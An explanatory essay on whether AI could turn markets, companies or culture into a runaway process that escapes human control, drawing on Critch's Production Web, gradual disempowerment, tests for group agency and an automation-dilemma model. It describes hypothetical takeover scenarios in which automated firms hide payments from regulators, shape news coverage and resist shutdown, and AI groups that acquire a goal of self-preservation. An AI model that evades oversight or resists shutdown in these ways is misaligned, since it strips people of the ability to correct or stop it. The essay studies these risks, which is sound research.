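# Could AI turn markets, institutions or culture into a runaway agent?

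## The question and the terms it needs

In AI safety research, loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop a system and have no clear way to regain that ability. Researchers usually picture one powerful AI system, or several working together, outwitting the people who supervise it. Some researchers describe how humans might also lose control to a collective process, meaning a pattern of behaviour that many people, organisations or AI systems produce by interacting, such as a price war or the spread of a belief. AI systems would keep the process running, it would go on harming people, and nobody would be able to stop it, even though no single AI system had seized control.

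Published definitions allow for this. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers people passively ceding control as well as AI systems undermining control measures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and strong trust in AI systems among the reasons people might hand over important decisions.

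The worry also has a stronger form, in which the economy or the culture itself becomes a kind of runaway agent. That version contains four premises, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Collective processes can move in a direction that none of their members chose.
2. AI could let such processes run without human participation.
3. The result would act as an agent: something whose behaviour is easy to predict if one treats it as pursuing goals and adjusting its actions to reach them.
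4. Humans could not correct it.

Few people would dispute that collectives can drift. For example, two petrol stations on the same road can cut prices week after week until both lose money, though neither owner wants that. The claim that such a process could run without people is a forecast about technology and costs. Whether humans could correct the result depends on politics at least as much as on machines. The agency premise concerns how best to predict the process, which could be dangerous even if that premise is false.

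### Where the idea comes from

Scott Alexander (2014), a psychiatrist and blogger, described in *Meditations on Moloch* what he called multipolar traps, in which competition for one thing rewards whoever sacrifices some other value to get it, and rivals must then make the same sacrifice or drop out. He took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and explained that picturing the system as an agent mainly shows how unlike an agent it is. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016) he imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers, its chief executive and eventually its human owners with algorithms and robots, and then a whole economy of such companies trading with one another. He did not expect this, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably arrive first and upset everything. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic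 Processes (RAAPs)*, credited both essays and added that it may hardly matter which company or machine takes which step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state, describing a slow loss of human influence over all three as AI replaces human participation in them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, adds an earlier stage, in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems working alone. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that such scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe with hardly anyone fighting back.

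### Danger without an agent

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to play out no matter which agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The group still arrives if the people at the front change places with the people at the back.

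Companies can play the same role as the walkers. Each company that automates its management gains an advantage over those that don't. If one board refuses on principle, a competitor takes its customers, and the economy ends up about as automated as it would have been otherwise. In Critch's stories, automation continues until the companies supply one another without human workers, and humans die out as industry depletes or destroys the resources they need to live.

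Three of the four premises hold in that story: nobody chose the direction, the process runs without people, and people cannot correct it. But the story needs no overall agent. Competitive pressure keeps the process on course by favouring faster producers and eliminating slower ones, without anyone aiming at the result. Critch calls this pressure a control loop. He declines to call the process an agent because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth, but he sketches an informal definition for readers who want to try calling it one.

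So even a good argument that markets have no goals does not show that people are safe from them. Proof of agency would not establish danger either, since companies are arguably agents already, and courts, customers and their own staff correct them all the time.

Whether something is an agent affects what we should expect when somebody interferes with it. If one path to its goal is blocked, an agent looks for another, including paths that nobody thought to block. A process that depends on competitive pressure may stop when the pressure eases. Critch remarks that it can be easier to talk a whole group out of walking to a restaurant than to persuade one person to leave the group. The distinction isn't clean, though, because companies can move to another country when one passes a strict rule, and from a distance that looks much like an agent adjusting.

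Engineers use the term "AI agent" for a type of product, an AI system that takes many actions in sequence, with tools such as a web browser, to complete a task. Filling a market with AI agents does not by itself make the market an agent.

Alignment also needs a wider meaning than usual. Researchers mostly apply the word to single AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues also use it for social systems, to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They don't claim that an aligned economy is just. The wider meaning lets them describe how an economy might drift away from what people want even if every AI system in it does exactly what its owner asked.

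### Self-sustaining, runaway and out of control

Feedback means that what a process does now affects what it does next. Positive feedback reinforces a change. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task and so stop investing in the human skills for it, which makes the takeover more likely. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when workers respond to a pay cut by striking.

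A small calculation helps to separate three properties that people tend to run together. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let a process have some level of activity, and let *h* be the input that humans add from outside in each period:

next activity = *a* × present activity + *h*

With *a* = 0.8 and *h* = 20, activity settles at 100, where people replace the fifth that fades in each period. A process that starts at 50 rises to 60, then 68, and continues towards 100. If the human input stops, activity falls from 100 to 80, then 64, and continues towards zero. With *a* = 1.05, the process grows without human input and doubles about every 14 periods.

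| Period | *a* = 0.8, *h* = 20 | *a* = 0.8, *h* = 0 | *a* = 1.05, *h* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 105 |
| 2 | 100 | 64 | 110 |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 163 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 265 |

A self-sustaining process can continue without human labour, money, attention or consent. In the calculation, this requires *a* to be at least 1. At exactly 1, activity would stay at 100 for ever without growing. Alexander offered a toy example: one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade with each other whether or not anybody else wants either product. He thought such a closed loop would form only by accident or at the whim of somebody very rich, because companies arise to meet human demand, however indirectly, and no human demands a closed loop. He also said he did not know whether a whole economy of companies could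 form one.

A runaway process grows through its own feedback, with nothing inside it that stops the growth. People can be part of that feedback. A bank run grows because each withdrawal frightens other depositors, and it would end if they all stayed at home. In the calculation, *a* includes such human reactions. If they account for 0.25 of the 1.05, then without them *a* drops to 0.8 and the activity dies away. The process is therefore runaway but not self-sustaining. No real process grows by 5 per cent for ever, because something eventually runs short. But in Critch's stories, the shortages include things people need, such as farmland and drinking water.

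A process with *a* = 1.05 is out of control only if humans cannot lower *a*, for example through a tax or a ban. Even if they can, they have to act on the process itself, probably against those who profit from it, because withdrawing their input will not stop it. Withdrawal would end a process with *a* = 0.8, which depends on that input. In one of Critch's stories, governments find no way to act on the process short of a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

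The calculation holds *a* fixed, which is roughly what Jedlička objects to. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risk, and leave out the mobilisation and conflict that AI would provoke. This is too harsh, because they discuss strikes, boycotts, votes and uprisings, and argue that AI would weaken each of them. But they say much less about a backlash that grows as the harm grows, and *a* is unlikely to stay fixed while large numbers of people lose their livelihoods. The dispute is about whether resistance would grow faster than automation weakened it.

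### Why social systems serve people at all

Most versions of the worry share an idea that Kulveit and colleagues state most fully. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems aligned with their interests partly by deliberate means such as voting, boycotts and choosing what to buy. The rest of the alignment exists because the systems cannot run unless people work, buy, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.

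Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and that money comes mainly from doing work that companies need. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of it for over a century. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their pay, and with it their influence over what the economy produces, unless there were redistribution on a scale nobody has tried.

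States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security forces with people, who may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Culture depends on people too. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a population of variants (ideas, practices, beliefs and values) that spread from one carrier to another and compete with each other. A variant that ruins its community tends to vanish when that community loses out to its neighbours, which has put some limit on how harmful a lasting belief can be.

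Dependence does not guarantee decent treatment. Slave economies relied on the labour of people who were treated atrociously. Kulveit and colleagues concede that systems which relied on people have still driven them to murder and genocide. They claim only that this reliance left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. On that reading, dependence limits how badly a system can treat people and still last, and automation could remove that limit.

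The harder question is how much of today's alignment rests on dependence and how much on law, morality and elections, which might survive without it. Kulveit and colleagues say that the contribution of dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. That is a fair point, but for the same reason nobody has measured what would happen without it. The nearest cases are partial, such as states that live on oil revenue and need less from their citizens.

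In the calculation, people can end a process by withholding *h* because the process depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will take over the human share of the work piece by piece, with each step profitable for whoever takes it, until withholding *h* no longer disrupts the process.

### Four routes

Such a process might arise in four ways. Competition between companies could reward those that hand their decisions to AI, until automated firms trade mostly with one another and human customers matter little. Existing institutions, such as companies and states, could keep pursuing profit or power after AI has replaced the employees, taxpayers and soldiers whose cooperation used to restrain them. Culture could change direction if AI systems came to create, select and pass on beliefs and practices, so that a belief could spread without benefiting the people who hold it. Networks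 of AI agents could share information and divide up work until the network had goals or capabilities that no single member had.

The agency premise seems more natural for some of these routes than others. Hardly anyone would call a price war an agent, but lawyers and economists routinely talk about companies as if they had aims. Lately, the strongest language has been about networks of AI agents. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared such swarms to a colony of bees, which he said may be better viewed as having a single mind (CBS News, *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*).

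## When a group or a process counts as an agent

Krueger suggested that a swarm of AI agents is better viewed as one mind. Whether that is right depends partly on what makes something one agent. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different answers for some ordinary things. Five cases show the differences: a termite colony, a company, a stock market, an ideology, and a thousand copies of one AI model working on one task. None of the tests requires consciousness, so a company could pass them all without feeling anything.

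### Predicting behaviour from goals

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. You treat something as if it had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance, and predict what it will do on that basis. It counts as an agent if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", a condition quoted in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021). Volcanoes and the solar system don't meet this condition, because physical laws predict them better. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground tells you only that it will fall, whereas if you know that a woman wants tea, you can predict that she will walk to the kitchen and that she will boil water in a pan if the kettle doesn't work.

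*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) follows Dennett in ascribing goals to a group only where this helps to predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, supposing that a termite colony is trying to build a mound helps to predict much of what the colony does, while supposing the same of a single termite helps little.

A company easily counts as an agent, because you can predict what it will do from its goals without knowing who works there. If a rival closes, for example, you can expect the company to go after the rival's customers. List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. A stock market is a weaker case, because the traders' own goals explain most of what prices do, and treating the market as having goals adds little. You can predict that an ideology with missionaries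 will outlast one whose believers are told to keep quiet, but you can do so from knowing how ideologies spread, and attributing goals to the ideology adds nothing. The behaviour of a thousand copies of a model is highly predictable from their task, at least if they work together.

Because predictions can be more or less useful, agency on this view comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break agency into seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva has a few of these to a small extent. It swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds somewhere on a reef to settle. A grain of sand in the same current may follow a similar path with none of these capacities. Chai and Railton add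 that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency.

### Groups that form their own judgements

List prefers a more demanding test, under which an agent must have states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and must be able to act on the two together. He treats success with the intentional stance as good evidence that something meets these conditions, but not as the same thing as meeting them.

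In a company, the accounts and sales forecasts might represent how things are, and the approved targets how the company would like them to be. People produce these documents, but List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that a company's "view" cannot always be shorthand for what most of its directors think. Their argument relies on a problem called the discursive dilemma.

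Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a factory. They agree that the company should build it if and only if demand will last (*p*) and the site will be ready in time (*q*).

| | Demand will last (*p*) | Site will be ready (*q*) | Build (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

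Although each director is consistent, the board is inconsistent if it takes a majority vote on every question, because it then accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects "*p* and *q*". It needs a rule to avoid this inconsistency. If the directors vote only on whether to build, the company doesn't build, even though a majority would reject each reason for not building. If they vote only on *p* and *q* and deduce the decision from the results, the company builds, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

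The company's decision can differ even more from its directors' views. If there is a third requirement, that the government will grant a licence, and each director doubts a different one of the three, every requirement passes by two votes to one. The company then builds, even though no director believes it should.

List cites formal results that generalise this. The members' views and the group's procedure together still determine the group's view, but you generally can't work out the group's view on a question from the members' views on that same question. An outsider who asked the three directors whether to build would hear "no" three times and wrongly predict that the board would decide against building. To predict correctly, the outsider would have to treat the board as having its own beliefs, formed by its own procedure.

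Many groups have no such procedure. List does not count the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as a group agent, nor workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. The strikers may share an intention and produce a joint result, but in his view it is still the individuals who act.

A stock market does not meet this standard. Its prices combine what traders know, which is arguably a kind of representation, but nothing in the market represents a goal of its own. An ideology does not meet the standard either, though a church or party organised around it may. The termite colony is a doubtful case because its scent trails carry information, but it is hard to point to anything besides the mound itself that encodes the goal of having a mound.

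Whether the thousand copies count as a group agent depends on how they are set up. If each copy receives the same task and works alone, they are no more a group agent than pedestrians walking in the same direction. If they keep a shared record of findings, hand out jobs and have a rule for settling disagreements, they meet List's conditions about as well as a company does. List suggests viewing group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware. On his account, a company can act only when some of its members act. If all its members were copies of a model, the company would be a group agent with no people in it.

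### Changing what an action does

Both tests so far leave room for argument about what counts as a useful prediction or a representation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an experimental test instead. It defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow of water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

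Their main example is a mouse that can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The chances of reaching the cheese are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, the results of going left and right swap. A mouse that wants cheese learns this over repeated trials and starts going left, whereas a clockwork mouse would keep going right.

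A change in behaviour is not enough evidence, because the mouse might have changed for some unrelated reason, so Kenton and colleagues add two checks. First, they remove every effect of the action and see whether the behaviour stops responding. If it does, the mouse was adapting for the sake of the effect. Second, they cut each outcome off from its later consequences to find the one the mouse values for itself. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, so position was only a means. It would still adjust to where the cheese was even if eating cheese led to nothing further, so it values cheese for itself.

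In principle, an investigator could find out in this way what goals a company or a swarm pursues without trusting its published aims. But the answer depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. If you rewire a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that produced it does count as one, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems that stop learning once training ends, although an AI agent built on a language model can often change its plan after reading that circumstances have changed.

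The termite colony and the ideology look much like the thermostat. If mounds stopped protecting termites, an existing colony would probably keep building them, though natural selection might alter the instinct over many generations. An ideology does not change by itself when sermons move from the village square to online video, but believers revise it, and the versions that recruit more people online will spread. Both cases pass the test if the selection process is included, but then what adapts is the whole process, which is not what people usually mean by "the colony" or "the ideology".

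Traders in a stock market adapt to what their trades earn them. The market itself would count as an agent only if trading also adapted to some outcome beyond what the traders want, and it is hard to name one.

The procedure assigns decisions to the same agent when they serve the same goal, so it counts the thousand copies as one agent if they share a goal, however little they communicate. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a fault. Their example is a robot that helps a human and shares the human's goal, and the procedure merges the two into a single agent. They hope that later work will separate such cases. Until then, classifying the thousand copies as one agent shows little more than that they share a goal.

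The number of agents in a system can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. Kenton and colleagues examine a common design for learning systems, in which one component chooses actions and another advises it by estimating how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this design contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains a single agent that tries to influence its surroundings to gain reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. But an analyst who treats only the adviser as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. Someone who studies a collective by examining only its most interesting member could make the same mistake.

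*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a further difficulty with the procedure, which can find an agent in one description of a system and none in another, even when the two descriptions are essentially the same causal model. The paper proposes a continuous measure based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour, which brings the causal approach back quite close to Dennett's.

### Processes that survive the loss of a member

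Critch instead starts with the process and asks how little it depends on its members. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he calls his group's walk to a restaurant robust because it continues when someone wanders off, and agent-agnostic because the walkers can swap roles.

Critch gives a grimmer example, in which two countries try to deter each other from attacking. In one version, each country has a detection system that retaliates automatically. In another, officials watch the screens under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. In both versions, one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. For Critch, the process is the practice of answering threats with threats, and it doesn't matter whether a machine or an official carries out the last step. He also says such processes need not be harmful, and endorses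 a proposal for competition between providers of AI regulation as an example of a process that would protect people.

Critch expects calling such processes agents to create more confusion than insight, but he gives an informal definition for readers who want to do so. First, the boundary between the process and its environment must cut across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, which he calls host agents. Second, the process must tend to keep functioning if somebody interferes with the part of it that runs on one host. The group's walk to the restaurant meets both conditions. It includes only part of what each walker thinks and does, and the group still gets there even if one walker falls behind.

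Nearly everything passes this test. A stock market survives the departure of any single trader, and an ideology survives the loss of any single believer. A termite colony and a large company can replace their workers. The thousand copies pass if the others take over when one fails. A traffic jam arguably passes too, since cars leave at the front and join at the back, and towing one away doesn't clear the road. But treating the jam as something with goals explains little about it. That is a good reason to follow Critch's advice and use his idea to find processes that are hard to stop, without calling them all agents.

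### Goals and capabilities that no member has

A group agent can be ordinary. If three friends form a company to open a café, the company is a group agent with the same aim they had. Safety researchers worry more about groups that turn out to have aims or abilities that nobody gave them.

Hammond and colleagues call this emergent agency. They define emergent behaviour as behaviour that a collection of interacting parts shows but none of the parts shows individually, and they distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A termite colony has both, since one termite may be unable to build a mound and it makes little sense to say that one termite is trying to. But a group can have one without the other, because its goals don't depend on how able it is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses almost the same definition, describing populations of agents with new collective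 capabilities or goals that no single agent has.

As an example of a group capability, Hammond and colleagues imagine linking an AI system that plans research with one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Together they might design dangerous compounds far beyond what any one of them could design. As an example of a group goal, they imagine moderation bots on a social network. Each bot is programmed only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, yet the group gradually shifts users' political views. They also suggest that AI agents might come to rely on one another so heavily that the group acquires the goal of keeping itself going, even though no single agent has any interest in self-preservation.

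These examples are hypothetical. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of a swarm of simple construction robots that built large structures without central direction. They knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and no case of any kind that posed an obvious risk. Later experiments and incidents involving groups of AI agents have given researchers more cases to debate.

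It is hard to say where emergence begins. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from mere accumulation, and one of their examples of accumulation is an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), who split harmful tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with fewer. When the task was to generate vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time and the pair 43 per cent. This may count as accumulation because the experimenters did the splitting, even though the pair did far better than either model alone.

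A company can have emergent capabilities, such as building an airliner, which no employee could do alone. It can also have emergent goals, as when the board in the example commits the company to a factory that no director favours. A stock market combines information that no trader holds in full, so it has an emergent capability, but it doesn't obviously have a goal. An ideology can get strangers to cooperate, which no believer could do alone, but any apparent goal of winning converts may just be the goal of its believers.

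A thousand copies of an AI do not gain an emergent goal merely by working together, because each copy already has the goal. If they finish in an hour what one copy would finish in a thousand hours, they have only added up their labour. Emergence would require something that no copy has alone, such as the ability to catch errors by checking one another's work, or a goal of keeping the group running.

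### The verdicts side by side

| | Intentional stance | Group agency | Causal test | Critch's informal definition | Emergent agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termite colony | Yes | Doubtful | Mainly if one includes evolution | Yes | Capabilities and goals |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Capabilities, sometimes goals |
| Stock market | Weakly | No | Probably not | Yes | Capabilities |
| Ideology | Weakly | No | Only if one includes selection among its versions | Yes | Capabilities, goals doubtful |
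| Thousand copies of one model | Yes, if they work together | Depends on how they are organised | Yes, perhaps wrongly | Yes, if others take over from a failed copy | Capabilities perhaps, but the shared goal is not emergent |

List discusses firms, as do Kenton and colleagues, and Hammond and colleagues discuss termites. Most of the other entries apply the tests to new cases, and a reader could reasonably dispute several of them.

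The company does well on every criterion. The market and the ideology have some capabilities that their members lack, but the only definition they clearly meet is the one Critch offered without recommending it. So the claim that AI could create a runaway *agent* is easier to defend for companies than for whole economies or cultures.

The thousand copies look more like a single agent than a market does, but if they pursue something harmful, the most likely explanation is that the model had the harmful goal before anyone copied it. That would be an ordinary alignment failure in one AI system, repeated in every copy. Large groups of copies could become common. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate and that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies.

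### Is it only a metaphor?

People who discuss this online often talk about Moloch, hive minds, or egregores, an occult term for spirits supposedly brought into being by a group's shared thoughts. Critics object that this is reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. Someone who pictures competition as an enemy may expect it to plan ahead and hide its intentions, which competition cannot do. Blaming Moloch for a decision also takes attention away from the people who made it and could have chosen differently.

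Philosophers have a similar dispute about more conventional groups. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how individuals come to synchronise their intentions.

The usual reply is that if treating a collective as an agent predicts its behaviour better than anything else does, it makes no sense to say that it isn't "really" an agent. List puts this as an argument with two premises. The first is that we cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave unless we ascribe agency to them. The second is that if we must ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. The reason is provisional because a better theory might do without the property. Physicists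 believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds.

This is a good defence of group agency for companies. Economists explain prices and investment by treating the firm as a single decision-maker, and the factory example shows how predictions based only on individual opinions can fail. The argument gives much less support to calling Moloch an agent. List's argument covers only collectives whose behaviour we cannot explain otherwise, and Critch explains the spread of automation through competitive pressure, without ascribing a goal to anything larger than a company. To defend calling Moloch an agent, one would need a prediction that follows from treating the economy as an agent but not from the incentives of the firms in it. For example, the economy might find a way around an obstacle that no individual firm had a reason to look for.

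A defender could appeal to Dennett, who requires only that describing something as an agent be useful, not indispensable. By that standard, we can say that the market "wants" lower wages whenever this is a convenient summary. But that doesn't give us reason to expect the market to resist attempts to change it.

### If we withhold the label

A process that we decide is not an agent may still kill people, as in Critch's war story about the malfunctioning detection system. Whether we call it an agent mainly affects where we intervene. Critch contrasts two approaches. One changes the agents involved, for example by making sure that every AI system has a strong preference against pushing humans aside. The other changes how agents interact, by reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways to interact. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary,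 and compares them to chemistry and biology, which can both describe the same body. In the war story, the first approach would include giving the officials better judgement, and the second would include an agreement on how to de-escalate after a false alarm.

Readers of Critch's post disagreed about how much attention the second approach deserves. One replied that the biggest problems with AI do concern agency, and that the post distracts from them. Another called the post one of the most important pieces on the subject because it shows that disaster doesn't require an agent that takes over the world. A definition of agency couldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about which danger is larger.

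In practice, refusing to call a group an agent can make it harder to hold anybody responsible when something goes wrong. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures and was sloppy at every level. Yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, partly because the law did not treat the company as a responsible agent. If it had, a court could have gone after the company's assets or its permission to operate. If no agent caused a harm, society can respond only as it does to a natural disaster, by preventing damage and helping the victims.

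Kenton and colleagues count something as an agent roughly if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different consequences. Whatever its philosophical faults, this is the most useful test for a regulator, because a fine changes the consequences of an action and works only on something that adapts to such changes. A company, for example, changes its behaviour when breaking a rule becomes expensive. A stock market can't be fined, but a government can tax or suspend trades, and the traders will respond. An ideology can't be fined either, but the organisations that promote it usually can.

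Regulators who mistake a market for an agent may waste time looking for someone to bargain with or punish. If they instead treat a well-organised group of AI agents as a loose crowd, they may shut down one copy or block one route and find that the rest have worked around it. Hammond and colleagues point out that methods for finding the goals of a single AI model may not carry over to a group, so looking inside the members may not reveal whether the group is an agent. An investigator would probably have to interfere with the group in small ways and see how it responded.

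## Competition between automated companies

A market meets few of the tests for agency, but the most detailed story of a collective process escaping human control is about one. Critch tells several versions of this story, which he calls the Production Web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. None of the companies in the story sets out to exclude people.

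### The Production Web

The story begins with competing technology firms selling managers software that analyzes a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. Companies in nearly every industry automate one layer of management after another, sometimes up to the chief executive, and those that hold back fall behind.

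Highly automated companies negotiate faster and can handle more deals at once, and they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities form a small economy with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything if they have raw materials, a site and electricity. Together these firms need nothing from other companies. One of them then develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years software and robots do nearly all the jobs, and the former staff have left with generous retirement packages.

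At first, people benefit because the companies sell them huge quantities of goods at very low prices. This makes it almost impossible to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law judges them largely by what they do for consumers. The companies also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators can then no longer follow the payments, so they learn little from audits. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

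By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to keep anyone content. They produce less and less for people and keep using up farmland, water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing the business, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, while stricter countries either relax theirs too or decline. In the fastest version, organisations that consist only of software find business partners online and take a commission. There are five of these organisations after a month, and within five months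 they have deals with almost every major company and run news sites that give the public a cheerful picture of events. Hardly anyone objects, because the organisations also build free houses.

In every version, automation increases, human control shrinks, and humans eventually die out. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which acts as a control loop that corrects any departure from that path. The order of events makes little difference, because the next company can gain by automating whichever activity still depends on slow humans. For example, banks that don't automate lose their customers to competitors that have.

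Weak competition weakens the loop. One reader who admired the post objected that nearly all the stories assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. The Production Web needs electricity, for example, and an electricity monopoly with human managers might survive for decades.

### Why companies might carry on regardless

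The directors of these companies might go ahead with automation even if they could all see where it was leading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten companies sell to one another's workers. A company that automates saves 10, but its former workers have less to spend, which costs each of the ten companies 2, including the one that automated. Each company is therefore 8 better off if it automates, whatever the others do, but if all ten automate, each ends up 10 worse off.

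| Other companies that automate | This company's result if it automates | This company's result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −10 |
| 9 | −10 | −18 |

Automating leaves a company 8 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each gains 10 and loses 20, which leaves it 10 worse off than if nobody had automated. Promising not to automate doesn't solve this, because a company that breaks its promise is still 8 better off.

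More competition makes the problem worse. Suppose automating saves a company 10 but reduces sales across all companies by 20. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it wouldn't automate. With two companies, each would bear 10 of the loss it caused and would be indifferent to automating. With three, each would bear less than 7 of the loss it caused, so all three would automate.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the general case. Let *s* be what a company saves by automating a job, *ℓ* the sales its whole industry loses as a result, and *N* the number of companies. Each company bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss, so if automation has no set-up costs, it automates whenever *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*. Companies that wanted to maximise their joint profits would automate only if *s* were greater than *ℓ*. In the illustration, *s* is 10, *ℓ* is 20 and *N* is 10, so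 each company automates even though this lowers their joint profits. The companies in the model foresee all the consequences, so better forecasts wouldn't help them.

The lost sales depend on three things:

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

Here *w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's goods, and *η* is the share of lost wages that new jobs or government payments replace. If the wage is 50, workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and a fifth of lost wages is replaced, then *ℓ* is 50 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20. A saving of 10 then means AI does the job for 40.

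So the ten companies suffer because AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers. If AI did the job for 10, each company would save 40, lose 20 and come out ahead even if all ten automated. In this basic model, *ℓ* can never exceed the wage, so once AI costs almost nothing, workers can still lose a lot from automation but owners as a group can't. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative figures, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, and some automation benefits owners collectively. Companies still automate too much if each further job is harder to automate than the last. In a very competitive industry, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. In an extension of the model where AI also raises output, better AI widens the gap, because companies automate to win customers from one another and their efforts cancel out.

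The dilemma therefore explains how a half-automated economy could hurt everyone, including the people making the decisions. It is less useful for explaining full automation with very cheap AI, where the question is who still has an income.

Some companies are already making large job cuts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. This is evidence that individual companies have an incentive to replace workers with AI, but it doesn't show that companies are running out of customers.

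### Wages, owners and other buyers

In their chapter on the economy, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier labour-saving technology. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know when arithmetic is needed and what the answer means. AI could do that part too, which would leave displaced workers without more complex jobs to move into. AI also has advantages unrelated to the quality of its work. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas training a person takes years. Human workers are also subject to minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI.

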